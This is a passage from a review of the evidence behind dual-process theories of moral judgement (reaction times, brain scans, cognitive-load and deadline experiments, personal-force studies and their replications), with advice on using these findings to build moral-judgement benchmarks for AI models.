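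McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, examined the data story by story and found that a few stories were producing the effect. When they removed the stories that fewer than 5% of participants had approved, the predicted pattern disappeared. People still took longer over personal stories than impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave.

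In an invented example of how this can happen, twenty people judge four personal stories. In every story that receives both answers, approving and rejecting take equally long.

| Story | "Appropriate" | "Inappropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 8 people, 6 seconds each | 12 people, 6 seconds each |
| Crying baby | 12 people, 7 seconds each | 8 people, 7 seconds each |
| Unpleasant boss | nobody | 20 people, 4 seconds each |
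| Attack on the wife | nobody | 20 people, 4 seconds each |
| Average of all answers | 6.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

The averages differ by 1.8 seconds, as they did in 2001, although nobody in the example needed extra time to approve. The quick answers to the last two stories are all in the right-hand column and lower its average.

Without those two stories, the averages are 6.6 and 6.4 seconds. The remaining 0.2-second difference is also spurious, since it appears only because the slower story had more approvals. Berker recommends calculating the difference within each story and then averaging those differences, which gives the correct answer of zero here. The crying-baby check does not make the original result sound, because its "usual rejections" presumably included the quick refusals to kill the boss.

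Berker called the original analysis "statistically invalid". In a work in progress, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) replied that the test was standard, but he conceded that an additional analysis by story would have exposed the problem. The test was a reasonable way to check whether other people would show the same gap on the same stories, but it could not establish whether other stories would produce one.

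Greene fully accepted the reanalysis of the reaction times. In his 2009 reply he called it "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and added that a colleague, Liane Young, had already found the problem in a similar reanalysis. He also acknowledged that it leaves unexplained why utilitarian judgements don't take longer if they need slow, controlled reasoning.

Greene's tentative answer comes from the participants in his 2008 cognitive-load experiment, when they had no second task. People who seldom gave utilitarian answers were slower when they did so, as the theory predicts, while people who often gave them were faster. An average over everyone can hide both patterns. A simpler explanation may be that people are quick to give whatever answer they usually give, but that would not explain why being more utilitarian was correlated with speed only for utilitarian answers, and not for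 non-utilitarian ones. Greene left the matter to future research.

That research has not supported the original prediction. According to Quinlan and Cohen, a 2017 meta-analysis by Baron and Gürçay found no convincing evidence that a slow utilitarian process sometimes overrides a fast deontological one.

### What the brain scans can show

McGuire's reanalysis and Greene's concession cover only reaction times. But people also judged the boss story in the scanner. A personal set that includes pointless cruelty might produce more emotion than the impersonal set even if the footbridge case did not. Analyzing the scans story by story could test this, but neither McGuire nor Greene does so in their exchange.

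The best-known objection to the scans concerns what psychologists call reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process took place because a certain brain region was active. How good the inference is depends on how often the region is active without that process. Suppose that a region is active in 80% of emotional tasks and 60% of unemotional ones, and that emotion was as likely as not to begin with. Seeing the region active then raises the probability of emotion only from 50% to 57%:

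0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57

If the region were active in only 10% of unemotional tasks, the probability would rise to 89%. These figures are invented, but the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2011 that the real regions are more like the first case. Quinlan and Cohen quote him as calling the scans "an extremely weak test of the dual-track hypothesis".

Activity in the "emotional" regions could plausibly reflect how vividly people imagined the stories. These regions belong to the default mode network, which is often most active when people have no outside task to attend to. Quinlan and Cohen cite a 2018 study in which activity in this network followed how much detail people were holding in mind, not the emotional tone of the experience. The personal stories may have been more vivid because a large stranger on a bridge is easier to picture than the victims of a policy. Greene's laboratory now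 takes a similar view of its own result. Greene and Young (2020) also give a role in moral judgement to systems that let people imagine complex, distant events.

The two sets of stories also differed in too many ways. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) points out that the personal stories were longer and more complex. The definition of "personal" also does not match the ordinary idea of harming someone up close. In Berker's example, a version of footbridge, you drop the stranger through a trapdoor that you operate from far away. This counts as personal because you create a new threat to a particular person. Greene and his colleagues had called their definition a "first cut", and Greene later said that it was clearly wrong and replaced it with personal force.

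Nor did the sets line up with utilitarian and deontological ethics. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* describes an impersonal story in which you could hire a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and take one of his eyes for you. Ninety-seven percent of people said no, and a utilitarian would hardly say yes. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five philosophers to classify such stories, they found a real choice between utilitarian and deontological options in fewer than half of the personal stories and fewer than half of the impersonal ones. (Berker and Quinlan and Cohen give different percentages for this exercise, but all of them are under 50%.)

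Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, argue that researchers must establish which judgement a participant has made before looking for its basis in the brain. For example, refusing to kill one's boss for convenience does not show that a participant is a deontologist.

### The 2004 scans and the problem of intuitive answers

Greene's reply to McGuire relied on newer evidence that did not need the personal/impersonal distinction. A 2004 scanning study by Greene and his colleagues combined 32 new people with the nine from the second 2001 experiment. It repeated the comparison of personal with impersonal stories and this time also detected more activity in the amygdala, another area linked with emotion. This is some evidence that the scan difference was not a fluke, though the study came from the same laboratory, used almost the same stories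 and included some old data. None of the scanning studies discussed here is a direct replication by an independent laboratory.

More importantly, the 2004 study compared approvals with rejections within difficult personal stories, meaning those that people took a long time to answer. As the theory predicts, part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people approved of the harm. This result links brain activity to the answers people gave, so it is much better evidence for the theory than the 2001 scans. Selecting slow answers should also leave out most of the quick refusals that had distorted the reaction-time results.

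The same study also found that activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the "emotional" areas from 2001, went with utilitarian answers. Greene and his colleagues conceded that this challenges the simple view that utilitarian judgement relies only on cognition and other moral judgement only on emotion. Greene later suggested that utilitarian judgements involve a different sort of emotion, more like a currency for weighing things than an alarm. Berker objects that the only support for this contrast is how the cases feel to Greene. Quinlan and Cohen go further and argue that a theory that can be adjusted to fit any active region is unfalsifiable. That seems too harsh for the prefrontal result, which could have failed to appear, but fair for explanations that researchers add after seeing the data.

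A deeper difficulty is that in cases like footbridge, the utilitarian answer is also the one that most people find counterintuitive. *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (Kahane et al., 2012) separated utilitarian answers from counterintuitive ones by adding cases in which lying would prevent harm and the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one.

| | Intuitive answer | Counterintuitive answer |
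|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Lie to prevent harm | Push the stranger |
| Deontological | Refuse to push the stranger | Refuse to lie |

A study that uses only footbridge-like cases compares the top right of this table with the bottom left, so it cannot show whether content or intuitiveness makes the difference. Kahane explains in *On the Wrong Track* that his team counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of 18 non-philosophers gave it as their unreflective judgement. (If all 18 had chosen by coin toss, a given answer would have reached 13 about 5% of the time.) A separate group then judged the cases in a scanner.

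The differences between utilitarian and deontological judgements depended almost entirely on how intuitive the judgements were. Approving of the push, a utilitarian judgement, and refusing to lie, a strongly deontological one, involved very similar brain activity.

This offers another explanation of the 2004 prefrontal result. People may need cognitive control to reach any answer that goes against their first reaction, whether or not it is utilitarian. Some form of two-process theory could still be true, but the pairing of emotion with deontology and reasoning with utilitarianism would result from the researchers' choice of stories. Of the objections to the scan evidence, this one matters most for how a benchmark labels its answers.

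### Patients with frontal damage

Scans show which regions are active during a judgement, but studies of brain damage can come closer to showing whether the judgement depends on those regions. Greene points to three laboratories, in Los Angeles, Iowa and Bologna, that independently derived predictions from his theory and confirmed them. All three found that patients with damage or disease affecting emotion made more utilitarian judgements. In the best-known study, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. By Greene's account, the patients made about five times as many utilitarian judgements as the comparison group in the personal dilemmas that normally divide people.

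One-sided stories cannot explain this result, which Greene notes was consistent across stories. But Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza pointed out that the damage extended beyond emotional areas into part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the 2004 study had linked with utilitarian answers. On a simple reading of the theory, damage there should make such answers rarer. Greene replied that these patients had no strong emotional reaction to overcome, so they did not need the region that normally helps people do so. He added that the region needed for the utilitarian reasoning itself was intact. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza were not persuaded, because the earlier scans had not tied that second region to utilitarian choices in difficult cases.

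Greene's explanation is coherent, but the evidence from the patients supports only half of his theory. It suggests that an emotional reaction normally holds people back from approving of the push, but it does not show that the people who approve are reasoning more.

*Cold or calculating?*, a 2013 scanning study, found that healthy people who tended to give counterintuitive utilitarian answers also tended to enjoy effortful thought, as Greene would expect. But they also tended to score higher on psychoticism, a trait that involves low empathy and antisocial tendencies. People with higher psychoticism scores had less activity in a brain area linked with empathy and guilt when they gave those answers. Some people may therefore approve of pushing one person to save five because they have thought hard about the five, and others because harming the one does not trouble them much.

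The wording of the questions also differed. Participants in Greene's studies judged whether an act was "appropriate", while Koenigs and colleagues asked participants whether they would do it. Berker notes that the answers can differ, since a person may think an act permissible but be unable to go through with it, or may be willing to do something they think impermissible. The patient results and the scans are therefore not strictly about the same judgement.

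### Moore's defence of the distinction

Even if the original stories were badly matched, people might still respond to something like the difference between personal and impersonal harm. Moore and colleagues tested this with 24 stories that each had two endings of almost equal length. In one story, the crew of a damaged submarine will suffocate unless you open a hatch, which will crush an unconscious crewmate. You shove the hatch open in the personal version and release it with an emergency switch in the impersonal one. Each participant saw only one version of a story.

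They began by reanalysing data from a 2008 experiment with these stories. People approved less of the personal version in 20 of the 24, so the effect did not come from a few odd cases. They then gave the stories to 35 students at Princeton and, in Chinese, to 41 students in Hong Kong. The table gives the change in approval, calculated from the averages they report.

| Feature of the story | Princeton | Hong Kong |
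|---|---|---|
| The harm is physically direct | −10 points | −12.5 points |
| The victim would die anyway | +18 points | +12 points |
| The sacrifice also saves the person acting | +14 points | +8 points |

These are average marginal component effects in percentage points, and they match the direction of three of the tendencies MoCa expects in people. None of the effects differed significantly between the two groups of students. The first row is the most convincing because it compares two endings of the same story, while the other rows compare different sets of stories. Moore and colleagues say those effects also held up when they treated stories rather than people as the cases.

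The matching was still imperfect. In one pair, the personal version has you throw a child out of an overloaded rowboat to save two others, and the impersonal version has you row away from a child in the water. The two versions therefore also differ in whether you kill the child or fail to rescue it, and many people think that difference matters a great deal in itself. The result is better evidence for a general difference between direct and indirect harm than for any exact account of what "direct" means.

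The timing evidence is weaker. Moore and colleagues separated the typical speed of people's answers from the long tail of slow ones:

average time = typical time (μ) + length of the slow tail (τ)

The researchers treated a longer tail in the reaction times as a sign of mental conflict. For personal stories at Princeton, the tail was 1.87 seconds for approvals and 1.53 for rejections, a significant difference. In Hong Kong it was 2.21 seconds for approvals and 1.98 for rejections, a trend that fell short of significance. The paper also prints a test statistic that would make the Hong Kong difference clearly significant, but the reported effect size (d = 0.29) fits the weaker result. The pattern of approval therefore reappeared in both places, but the timing effect, which the defence of dual-process theory depends on, appeared clearly only at Princeton.

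Even the Princeton result requires inferring mental conflict from a long tail, much as other work infers emotion from an active brain region. Quinlan and Cohen also note that the original 2008 paper, whose first author was also Moore, concluded that its data did not support the idea that people must override an emotional reaction to approve of such harms. The later, more favourable conclusion came from a finer analysis of the same data. When the endings were matched in length, people answered personal stories faster than impersonal ones, the opposite of what McGuire found in Greene's data. Overall speed evidently depends a good deal on how the stories are written.

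### What a benchmark builder can still use

Benchmark designers can ignore the disputes about brain regions and reaction times if they score a model on people's yes and no answers or on the direction of the effects in Moore's table. They should still present the effects as findings about particular stories and, in Moore's case, about students at two universities.

Anyone who reuses the 2001 stories should first remove the one-sided ones, or score them separately as a test of whether a model rejects pointless cruelty. Otherwise, a model that rejects every proposed harm will often agree with people, and that agreement doesn't show how it handles a real conflict. The builder should also check whether the human participants judged what is appropriate or said what they would do, and ask the model the same question.

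To call a model "utilitarian" or "deontological", a builder needs to test it on cases from all four cells of Kahane's table. A model that refuses to push the stranger but is willing to lie to prevent harm looks deontological on footbridge cases alone. Across both kinds of case, however, it is just giving the answers that most people find obvious. The label "deontological" would better fit a model that also refuses to lie.

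Labels such as "emotional" and "rational" have even less support and should not appear in a scoring key. There is also no dependable human result to compare with the time a reasoning model spends deliberating before it approves a harm, because the 2001 gap in response times was an artifact and later studies have not established a general one.

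## Checking the experiments that speed up or slow down moral judgement

Brain scans and response times show what accompanies a moral judgement, but dual-process theory is about what causes it. If controlled reasoning produces utilitarian answers, then distracting, tiring or hurrying people should make those answers rarer, and getting people to stop and think should make them more common. Psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments, using four main methods:

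- They distract people while they judge, for example by having them remember a pattern of dots (cognitive load).
- They tire or stress people beforehand, for example by keeping them awake all night (depletion).
- They set a deadline of a few seconds, or make people wait before answering.
- They tell people to rely on reason or on gut feeling, or warm them up with riddles whose obvious answer is wrong (induction).

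### The 2008 load experiment

In the best-known of these experiments, by Greene and colleagues, 82 people read difficult dilemmas, such as the crying-baby case, on a screen. In the load condition, digits scrolled beneath the text, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. As Quinlan and Cohen point out, the prediction was that load would make utilitarian answers slower, rarer or both.

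Cognitive load slowed utilitarian answers and left the speed of deontological answers unchanged, but it did not make utilitarian answers rarer. As a hypothetical example, 60% of people might approve of smothering the baby in both conditions, but take seven seconds with the digit task instead of six without it. This result is awkward for the theory that controlled reasoning overrules the emotional reaction, because if load weakens that reasoning, fewer people should give utilitarian answers.

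Greene and colleagues suggested that participants "were determined to push through" the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objects that this makes sense only if people knew in advance that they wanted to reach a utilitarian answer. A more charitable reading is that they knew only that they hadn't finished thinking, and took the extra time they needed. If so, a deadline should change verdicts even if distraction does not, because people under a deadline can't make up for lost concentration by taking longer.

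The slowdown also has a more mundane explanation. Utilitarian answers often depend on numbers, and the distracting task used numbers too, so people may have gone back to check how many lives were at stake. Scientific American suggests repeating the experiment with letters, colours or faces instead of numbers.

How quickly people answer also depends on how torn they feel. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* tested three groups on dilemmas in which the case for the sacrifice ranged from weak to strong, and found that people felt less conflicted at both ends of the range and when they gave extreme answers. A slow answer may therefore mean only that the case was close. A benchmark that scores yes and no answers needs evidence about verdicts, but the 2008 experiment found no effect on them.

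### Mixed results from later experiments

In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) list the attempts to repeat the slowdown. It did not appear in a replication with 85 people or in an experiment with 311. Other researchers found the effect on verdicts that Greene and colleagues had not found. The largest listed effect, a d of 0.73, came from 57 people, and small samples tend to produce striking results when researchers publish mainly their successes.

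Item sampling is a problem here too. In one experiment from *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), heavier load cut approval of the sacrifice from an average of 87% to 74%. The results by story look less general:

| Story | Approval under low load | Approval under high load |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 84% | 63% |
| Trolley | 86% | 86% |
| Hospital | 80% | 78% |
| Cave | 93% | 68% |

Nearly all of the drop comes from the plane and cave stories, with no change in the trolley story. The effect of load was no longer significant when the four stories were used as the unit of analysis. An analysis of four stories has little power, so load may have a real effect on some dilemmas, but this experiment can't support a claim about sacrificial dilemmas in general.

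Another study varied how many people the sacrifice would save. Under heavy load, people approved less often when killing one would save five, but not when it would save 500. This seems to support the theory, assuming that people can see without effort that saving 500 is worthwhile. But Quinlan and Cohen report that critics noticed the number saved affected the judgements only of people who were under load or short of time. This is odd if load is supposed to prevent people from weighing up the numbers.

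Experiments with deadlines have not supported the "push through" explanation either. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), about 1,100 people judged dilemmas either under time pressure or after a delay. Those under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for those who had to wait. The difference was not significant, and it was the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

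The effect of solving riddles before making moral judgements also failed to replicate. Bostyn and colleagues cite an experiment in which 91 people gave more utilitarian answers after solving riddles (d = 0.43). A replication with 297 people found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.13).

### A meta-analysis of 68 studies

Picking out individual experiments can make either side look right. A 2024 meta-analysis avoids this by statistically pooling results from 68 studies in 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in all. It included English-language studies that used any of the four methods and in which adults made a moral judgement about a sacrificial dilemma. It excluded studies of what people said they would do and studies of behaviour in economic games.

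Database searches produced 3,451 records, and following up citations added another 4,418. After screening, 48 articles with 72 studies met the criteria. Four of those studies lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect. None of the four had reported a significant result, so leaving them out is unlikely to have weakened the evidence for the theory.

The effect size was Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. A positive g means people gave more utilitarian answers when they had more opportunity or encouragement to deliberate. Some studies supplied several of the 109 effects, so the statistical model allowed for effects from the same study being related.

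| Results included | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| High-conflict personal dilemmas only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Process-dissociation studies | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Studies with a successful manipulation check | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| All published studies, trim-and-fill correction | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
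| All published studies, PET-PEESE correction | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |

The overall effect (g = 0.06) just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), but its size is more informative. If half of a hurried group approves of a sacrifice, an effect this size means that 52% or 53% of an unhurried group would. Even the top of the interval, 0.12, corresponds to only about 55%. The data are compatible with no average effect or a tiny one in the predicted direction, but not with a large one.

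Greene had argued that only personal dilemmas that divide people are suitable for testing the theory, because only they pit the two processes against each other. Restricting the analysis to those dilemmas did not produce a larger effect. The 12 studies that used process dissociation, a method that estimates utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately, did not give a significant result either. Their estimate is somewhat higher but less precise, because it is based on only 2,577 participants.

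Results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain. The pooled effect was 0.15 in both European and student samples, and significant in each. Some manipulations may work on some people, but no version of the theory predicts an effect in Europeans and not in North Americans, and comparing enough subgroups will produce a few significant results by chance.

### Missing studies

Researchers and journals may be less willing to publish a small study that contradicts a popular theory. If so, the small studies that are published will tend to support the theory, and larger ones will show weaker effects. The published results had this pattern. Hardly any small studies reported effects in the unexpected direction, and a standard test for this asymmetry was significant (p = 0.001).

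The last two rows of the table show attempts to correct for this. Trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies, 17 in this case, until the results are symmetrical, then recalculates the average. PET-PEESE uses the relationship between a study's precision and its result to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It produced a significant effect in the opposite direction, but the method is known to over-correct, so this is not good evidence that deliberation makes people less utilitarian. It is safer to conclude that the small positive average may be partly due to missing studies.

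### Weak manipulations and other replies

Defenders of the theory can reply that the manipulations were too weak to test it, and *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) gives good reasons to worry about this. A typical deadline is five to ten seconds, which may be long enough to deliberate, and people can start thinking while they read the instructions. Excluding participants who miss the deadline biases the sample, but including them dilutes the manipulation. People told to use their intuition may just give whatever answer they think an intuitive person would give.

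The meta-analysis gives this reply some support. In studies that confirmed that the manipulation had worked, the effect was 0.11 and significant. But it did not differ significantly from the effect in other studies, and the check was usually only that people had taken more or less time. Studies that combined several manipulations, which should be the strongest, had a pooled effect of −0.09.

The reply also weakens the case for the theory. If most of the manipulations failed, the experiments don't test the theory, so its supporters can't cite the successful ones either. The same problem applies to the complaint that the studies were poor. Many were small, few were preregistered, and over 40% did not report checking whether the manipulation worked. These flaws are a reason to run better experiments, but they don't justify continuing to cite the 2008 experiment as proof.

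Defenders have a similar problem if they reply instead that the dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking poorly. The meta-analyst finds that argument compelling but points out that most of the evidence for the theory comes from the same dilemmas. Another objection is that the analysis left out experiments that change people's mood or have them answer in a foreign language. Only two mood studies turned up, and neither clearly supports the theory. Answering in a foreign language seems to dull emotion rather than promote reasoning.

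More recent experiments with instructions have had different results. Simpson (2024) found that telling people to rely on reason raised their utilitarian scores, and replicated this in a preregistered study. That is better evidence than most of the older positive results, although people may still have been guessing what "reason" was supposed to favour. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. The effect of deliberation probably depends on what the experimenter asks people to think about.

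A broader meta-analysis gives the theory more support. In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) pooled research on moral dilemmas, cooperation, honesty and several other kinds of decision, and concluded that intuition favours avoiding harm to others, especially when harming them is also risky for oneself. This fits the idea that people intuitively refuse to push the stranger. But the conclusion describes a general tendency across many tasks, so it does not show that hurrying people will noticeably change their answers to a trolley case.

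### Quick utilitarian answers

If people have to overrule a first reaction to reach a utilitarian answer, most of those who end up with that answer should have started with a non-utilitarian one. Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested this by asking people to answer each dilemma twice, first with whatever came to mind immediately and then after careful thought.

According to Quinlan and Cohen, about 74% of the pairs were utilitarian both times. About 11% went from deontological to utilitarian, the change the theory describes, and 10% were deontological both times. The remaining 5%, roughly, went from utilitarian to deontological. Of the final answers that were utilitarian, 87.5% had been utilitarian from the start.

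These figures are strong evidence against the claim that utilitarian answers usually depend on correcting an intuition. Reflection did move answers a little in the predicted direction, since about half of the deontological first answers changed, compared with perhaps one in sixteen of the utilitarian ones. The sacrifice in these dilemmas also seems to have been fairly easy to accept, since about 85% of final answers favoured it. Dilemmas as divisive as the footbridge case might produce more corrections.

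*Dual processes and moral conflict* reports that people who refused the sacrifice were less confident, and found the decision harder, when refusing meant a worse outcome. Cognitive load did not remove this effect, so they had apparently noticed the case for the sacrifice without much effort. The paper suggests that a dilemma triggers two intuitions, one utilitarian and one deontological.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) defends this view more generally, and Greene has accepted part of it. He now agrees that neither kind of answer is reliably faster, but he still thinks they come from different processes, because damage to different parts of the brain has opposite effects. Unlike the patients with frontal damage, patients with damage to the hippocampus, which helps people imagine events, give more deontological answers. On his revised account, the utilitarian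 answer rests on an explicit understanding of costs and benefits, but seeing that five lives are more than one may not take much deliberation. Experiments with deadlines and distractions therefore provide little evidence for or against this version of the theory.

### Intelligence and the inclination to think

Bostyn and colleagues tested the link with reasoning in another way, by comparing people who differ in how well they reason. Their three studies included 675 people in total. Two groups of Belgian students took a timed test of 45 logic problems, and a group of North Americans took a vocabulary test that roughly measures general intelligence. All of them also judged sacrificial dilemmas.

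Intelligence had no detectable relationship with utilitarian judgement (r = −0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The data fitted no link 7.2 times better than the expected positive link. That ratio ranged from 2.7 to almost 200 under other starting assumptions, so its exact size means little, but no link always fitted better.

Bostyn and colleagues conclude that if deliberation matters, it is because of people's willingness to think rather than their ability. They suggest that people who enjoy thinking take longer to answer, which gives an initial emotional reaction time to fade. They also argue that the hard part is weighing the lives saved against the rules one would have to break, so intelligence could matter even though the arithmetic of one life against five is easy. This is plausible, but their studies did not test it.

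Patil et al. (2021) take the other side of this dispute. They found that people who reasoned better on non-moral problems also tended to give more utilitarian answers. Differences between the reasoning tests might explain the disagreement. In any case, a correlation across people can't show that reasoning produces the utilitarian answers. For example, people who like puzzles may also differ in how strongly they react to harm.

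### Short and long answers from AI models

A researcher could easily apply the two-process picture to AI models by calling a model's immediate answer its "intuition" and its answer after pages of written reasoning its "deliberation", then checking whether the second is more utilitarian. The human evidence gives no standard for judging the result, because deliberation has little or no average effect on people's verdicts. A model that becomes more utilitarian when it reasons at length is therefore behaving no more like a person than one whose verdicts stay the same.

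The comparison is also doubtful on the model's side. A deadline cuts short the thinking of someone who has feelings about pushing a stranger to his death, whereas switching off a model's written reasoning removes text that would have influenced its answer. Nothing in the human experiments suggests that what remains is an emotional reaction. A change in the answer shows that the written reasoning affects it, which may be worth knowing, but "intuition" and "deliberation" are the wrong names for it. Takemoto's finding that models which reason at length come closer to people's Moral Machine preferences is also about agreement and doesn't depend on a dual-process theory.

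A benchmark also should not assume that a longer answer is better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises psychologists for treating deliberate thought as correct by definition. A scoring rule that credits a model for moving from refusal to approval as it reasons would build in the same mistake, along with the assumption that utilitarian answers are right.

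A sounder test would give people and models the same stories twice, as Bago and De Neys did with people, and report all four patterns of first and final answers. Suppose one model approves of the sacrifice 79% of the time at first and 85% after reasoning, while another goes from 40% to 85%. Their final answers agree with people's equally often, but only the first model changes its answers about as much as people do. The researcher should also ask for the first, short answer twice. If a model gives different short answers to the same story 10% of the time, a 10% rate of change after reasoning may reflect only that inconsistency.

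## Checking the effect of personal force

The effect of personal force on moral judgments is easier to test than the thinking behind those judgments. An experimenter can have the victim pushed in one version of a story and dropped through a trapdoor in another, keep everything else the same, and compare the ratings. The effect also matters more to a benchmark like MoCa, which scores models on whether they respond to personal force as people do. The basic finding, that people object more to the push, has replicated very well. A further claim, that force matters mainly when the victim's harm is a means of saving the others, has replicated in some populations and is unresolved in others.

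### The original experiments

Pushing a man off a footbridge involves standing near him, touching him and using muscular force on him. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) presents four versions of the story to test which of these three features people object to. In each, Joe can save five workmen by sending a sixth, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into the trolley's path.

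| What Joe does | Near the victim | Touches him | Personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No |

Each row differs from the next in only one column. The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, and each person rated one version on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. (The paper lists 620 participants, but the group sizes it gives add up to 468.)

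Neither touching the victim nor distance made a significant difference, but personal force did. People rated the pole version lower than the nearby trapdoor version (d = 0.40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who read the trapdoor version rated it above the average for the pole version.

People might also object to a plan because they doubt that it would work. The researchers therefore asked participants what would probably happen in real life if Joe acted. Participants who expected a worse outcome than the story described gave lower ratings, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers controlled for these expectations.

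A second experiment used a scenario in which five swimmers are drowning and a speedboat can reach them only if it loses a passenger who cannot swim. On a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory", 91 online volunteers rated pushing him by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he falls off the back 3.3. The effect of force was larger in this experiment (d = 0.69), but its size is very uncertain because only about 30 people saw each version.

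Anyone labelling stories for a benchmark needs to know what counts as personal force. The agent's muscles must supply the force that hits the victim, so pushing someone with a pole counts, but shooting them or pulling a lever that drops a weight on them does not. Greene and colleagues leave open whether throwing something at the victim counts and whether pulling is equivalent to pushing, so a benchmark that includes such stories goes beyond the evidence.

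### Force combined with harm as a means

In all four footbridge versions, the man's death is a means of saving the five. To see whether force also matters when the death is a side effect, Greene and colleagues gave 366 people one of four other stories:

- The trolley goes onto a looped side track, where one man's body stops it (means, no force).
- The trolley goes onto the same loop, but a heavy weight behind the man stops it (side effect, no force).
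- Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off on the way (side effect, force).
- Joe has to push the man out of the way to reach the switch (means, force).

Only the last story received significantly lower ratings than the others. The researchers concluded that "something special happens when intention and personal force co-occur".

Their classification of the last story is questionable. Joe needs the man out of his way, but the plan would work just as well if the man landed safely, so on the usual definition the death is a side effect. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that the push is necessary but that the harm, strictly speaking, is not. The result may mean only that people think a deliberate shove is worse than a collision.

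Better evidence for the interaction comes from their reanalysis of 19 stories from a 2006 study by Fiery Cushman and others. These are the average ratings, again on a seven-point scale:

| | No personal force | Personal force | Effect of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means | 3.58 | 2.92 | −0.66 |
| Harm is a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 | +0.28 |

The interaction, −0.94, is the difference between the two effects. The analysis treated each story as one data point, which reduces the item-sampling problem. But only three of the stories combined force with harm as a means, and the interaction was barely significant (p = 0.04).

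Averaging the two effects gives −0.19. A model whose judgments reflected people's dislike of force in the means stories, but were unaffected by force in the others, would seem too sensitive to force when compared with that average.

### The replication in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 140 laboratories in 45 countries. A journal accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose their main analyses to suit the results. They sorted the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, which come from an earlier analysis of Moral Machine answers and are only loosely geographical. Each participant judged a trolley story and then a speedboat story with the same structure.

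The main analysis excluded 80.6% of the 27,502 people who finished the survey. The most common reason was that they already knew dilemmas of this kind (52.7%). Others found the material confusing (11.4%), had technical problems (7.9%) or were not native speakers of the survey's language (6.7%). Between 11% and 29%, depending on the story, could not correctly say what the agent had done. Many people were excluded for more than one reason.

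Excluding four-fifths of a sample could easily bias a result. Bago and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, first including participants familiar with this kind of dilemma, as they had planned, and later with nobody excluded.

To measure the effect of force, they compared the pole with the nearby trapdoor, and the oar with the sudden acceleration. The table gives Cohen's d. In every cell, people gave the version with force lower ratings.

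| Stories and sample | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, all exclusions | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Trolley, familiar people included | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Speedboat, all exclusions | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Speedboat, familiar people included | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The researchers evaluated these results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They decided in advance to count a factor above 10 as a replication, a factor below 1/10 as evidence of no effect, and anything in between as inconclusive. The smallest factor for any cell was 25. The effect also appeared in every cluster when no participants were excluded.

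The evidence for the effect of personal force is unusually good for moral psychology. The original estimate of 0.40 is near the middle of the new estimates. The highest estimate, 0.59, fell to 0.37 in the larger sample, so a benchmark builder should expect an effect between 0.3 and 0.5.

The replication tested thousands of participants but only two pairs of stories, so it is much stronger evidence about new people than about new stories. A trapdoor may also differ from a pole in more than force. Moore and colleagues' 24 pairs of stories did not isolate muscular force, but people approved less of the more direct harm in 20 of them. The direction of the effect is therefore likely to carry over to new stories, though its size may not.

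The participants came from 45 countries, but most were university students, their average age was 26, and all could take an online survey, so they were not a cross-section of humanity. Bago and colleagues call the effect universal, but they say the claim covers only the cultures they tested, which did not include small-scale hunter-gatherer societies.

The researchers also collected yes or no answers, which some benchmarks use, but analysed only the ratings, as planned. A drop of one point on the nine-point scale doesn't translate into a fixed drop in the percentage who say yes. The data are public, so a benchmark builder can calculate the percentages.

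### The interaction across cultures

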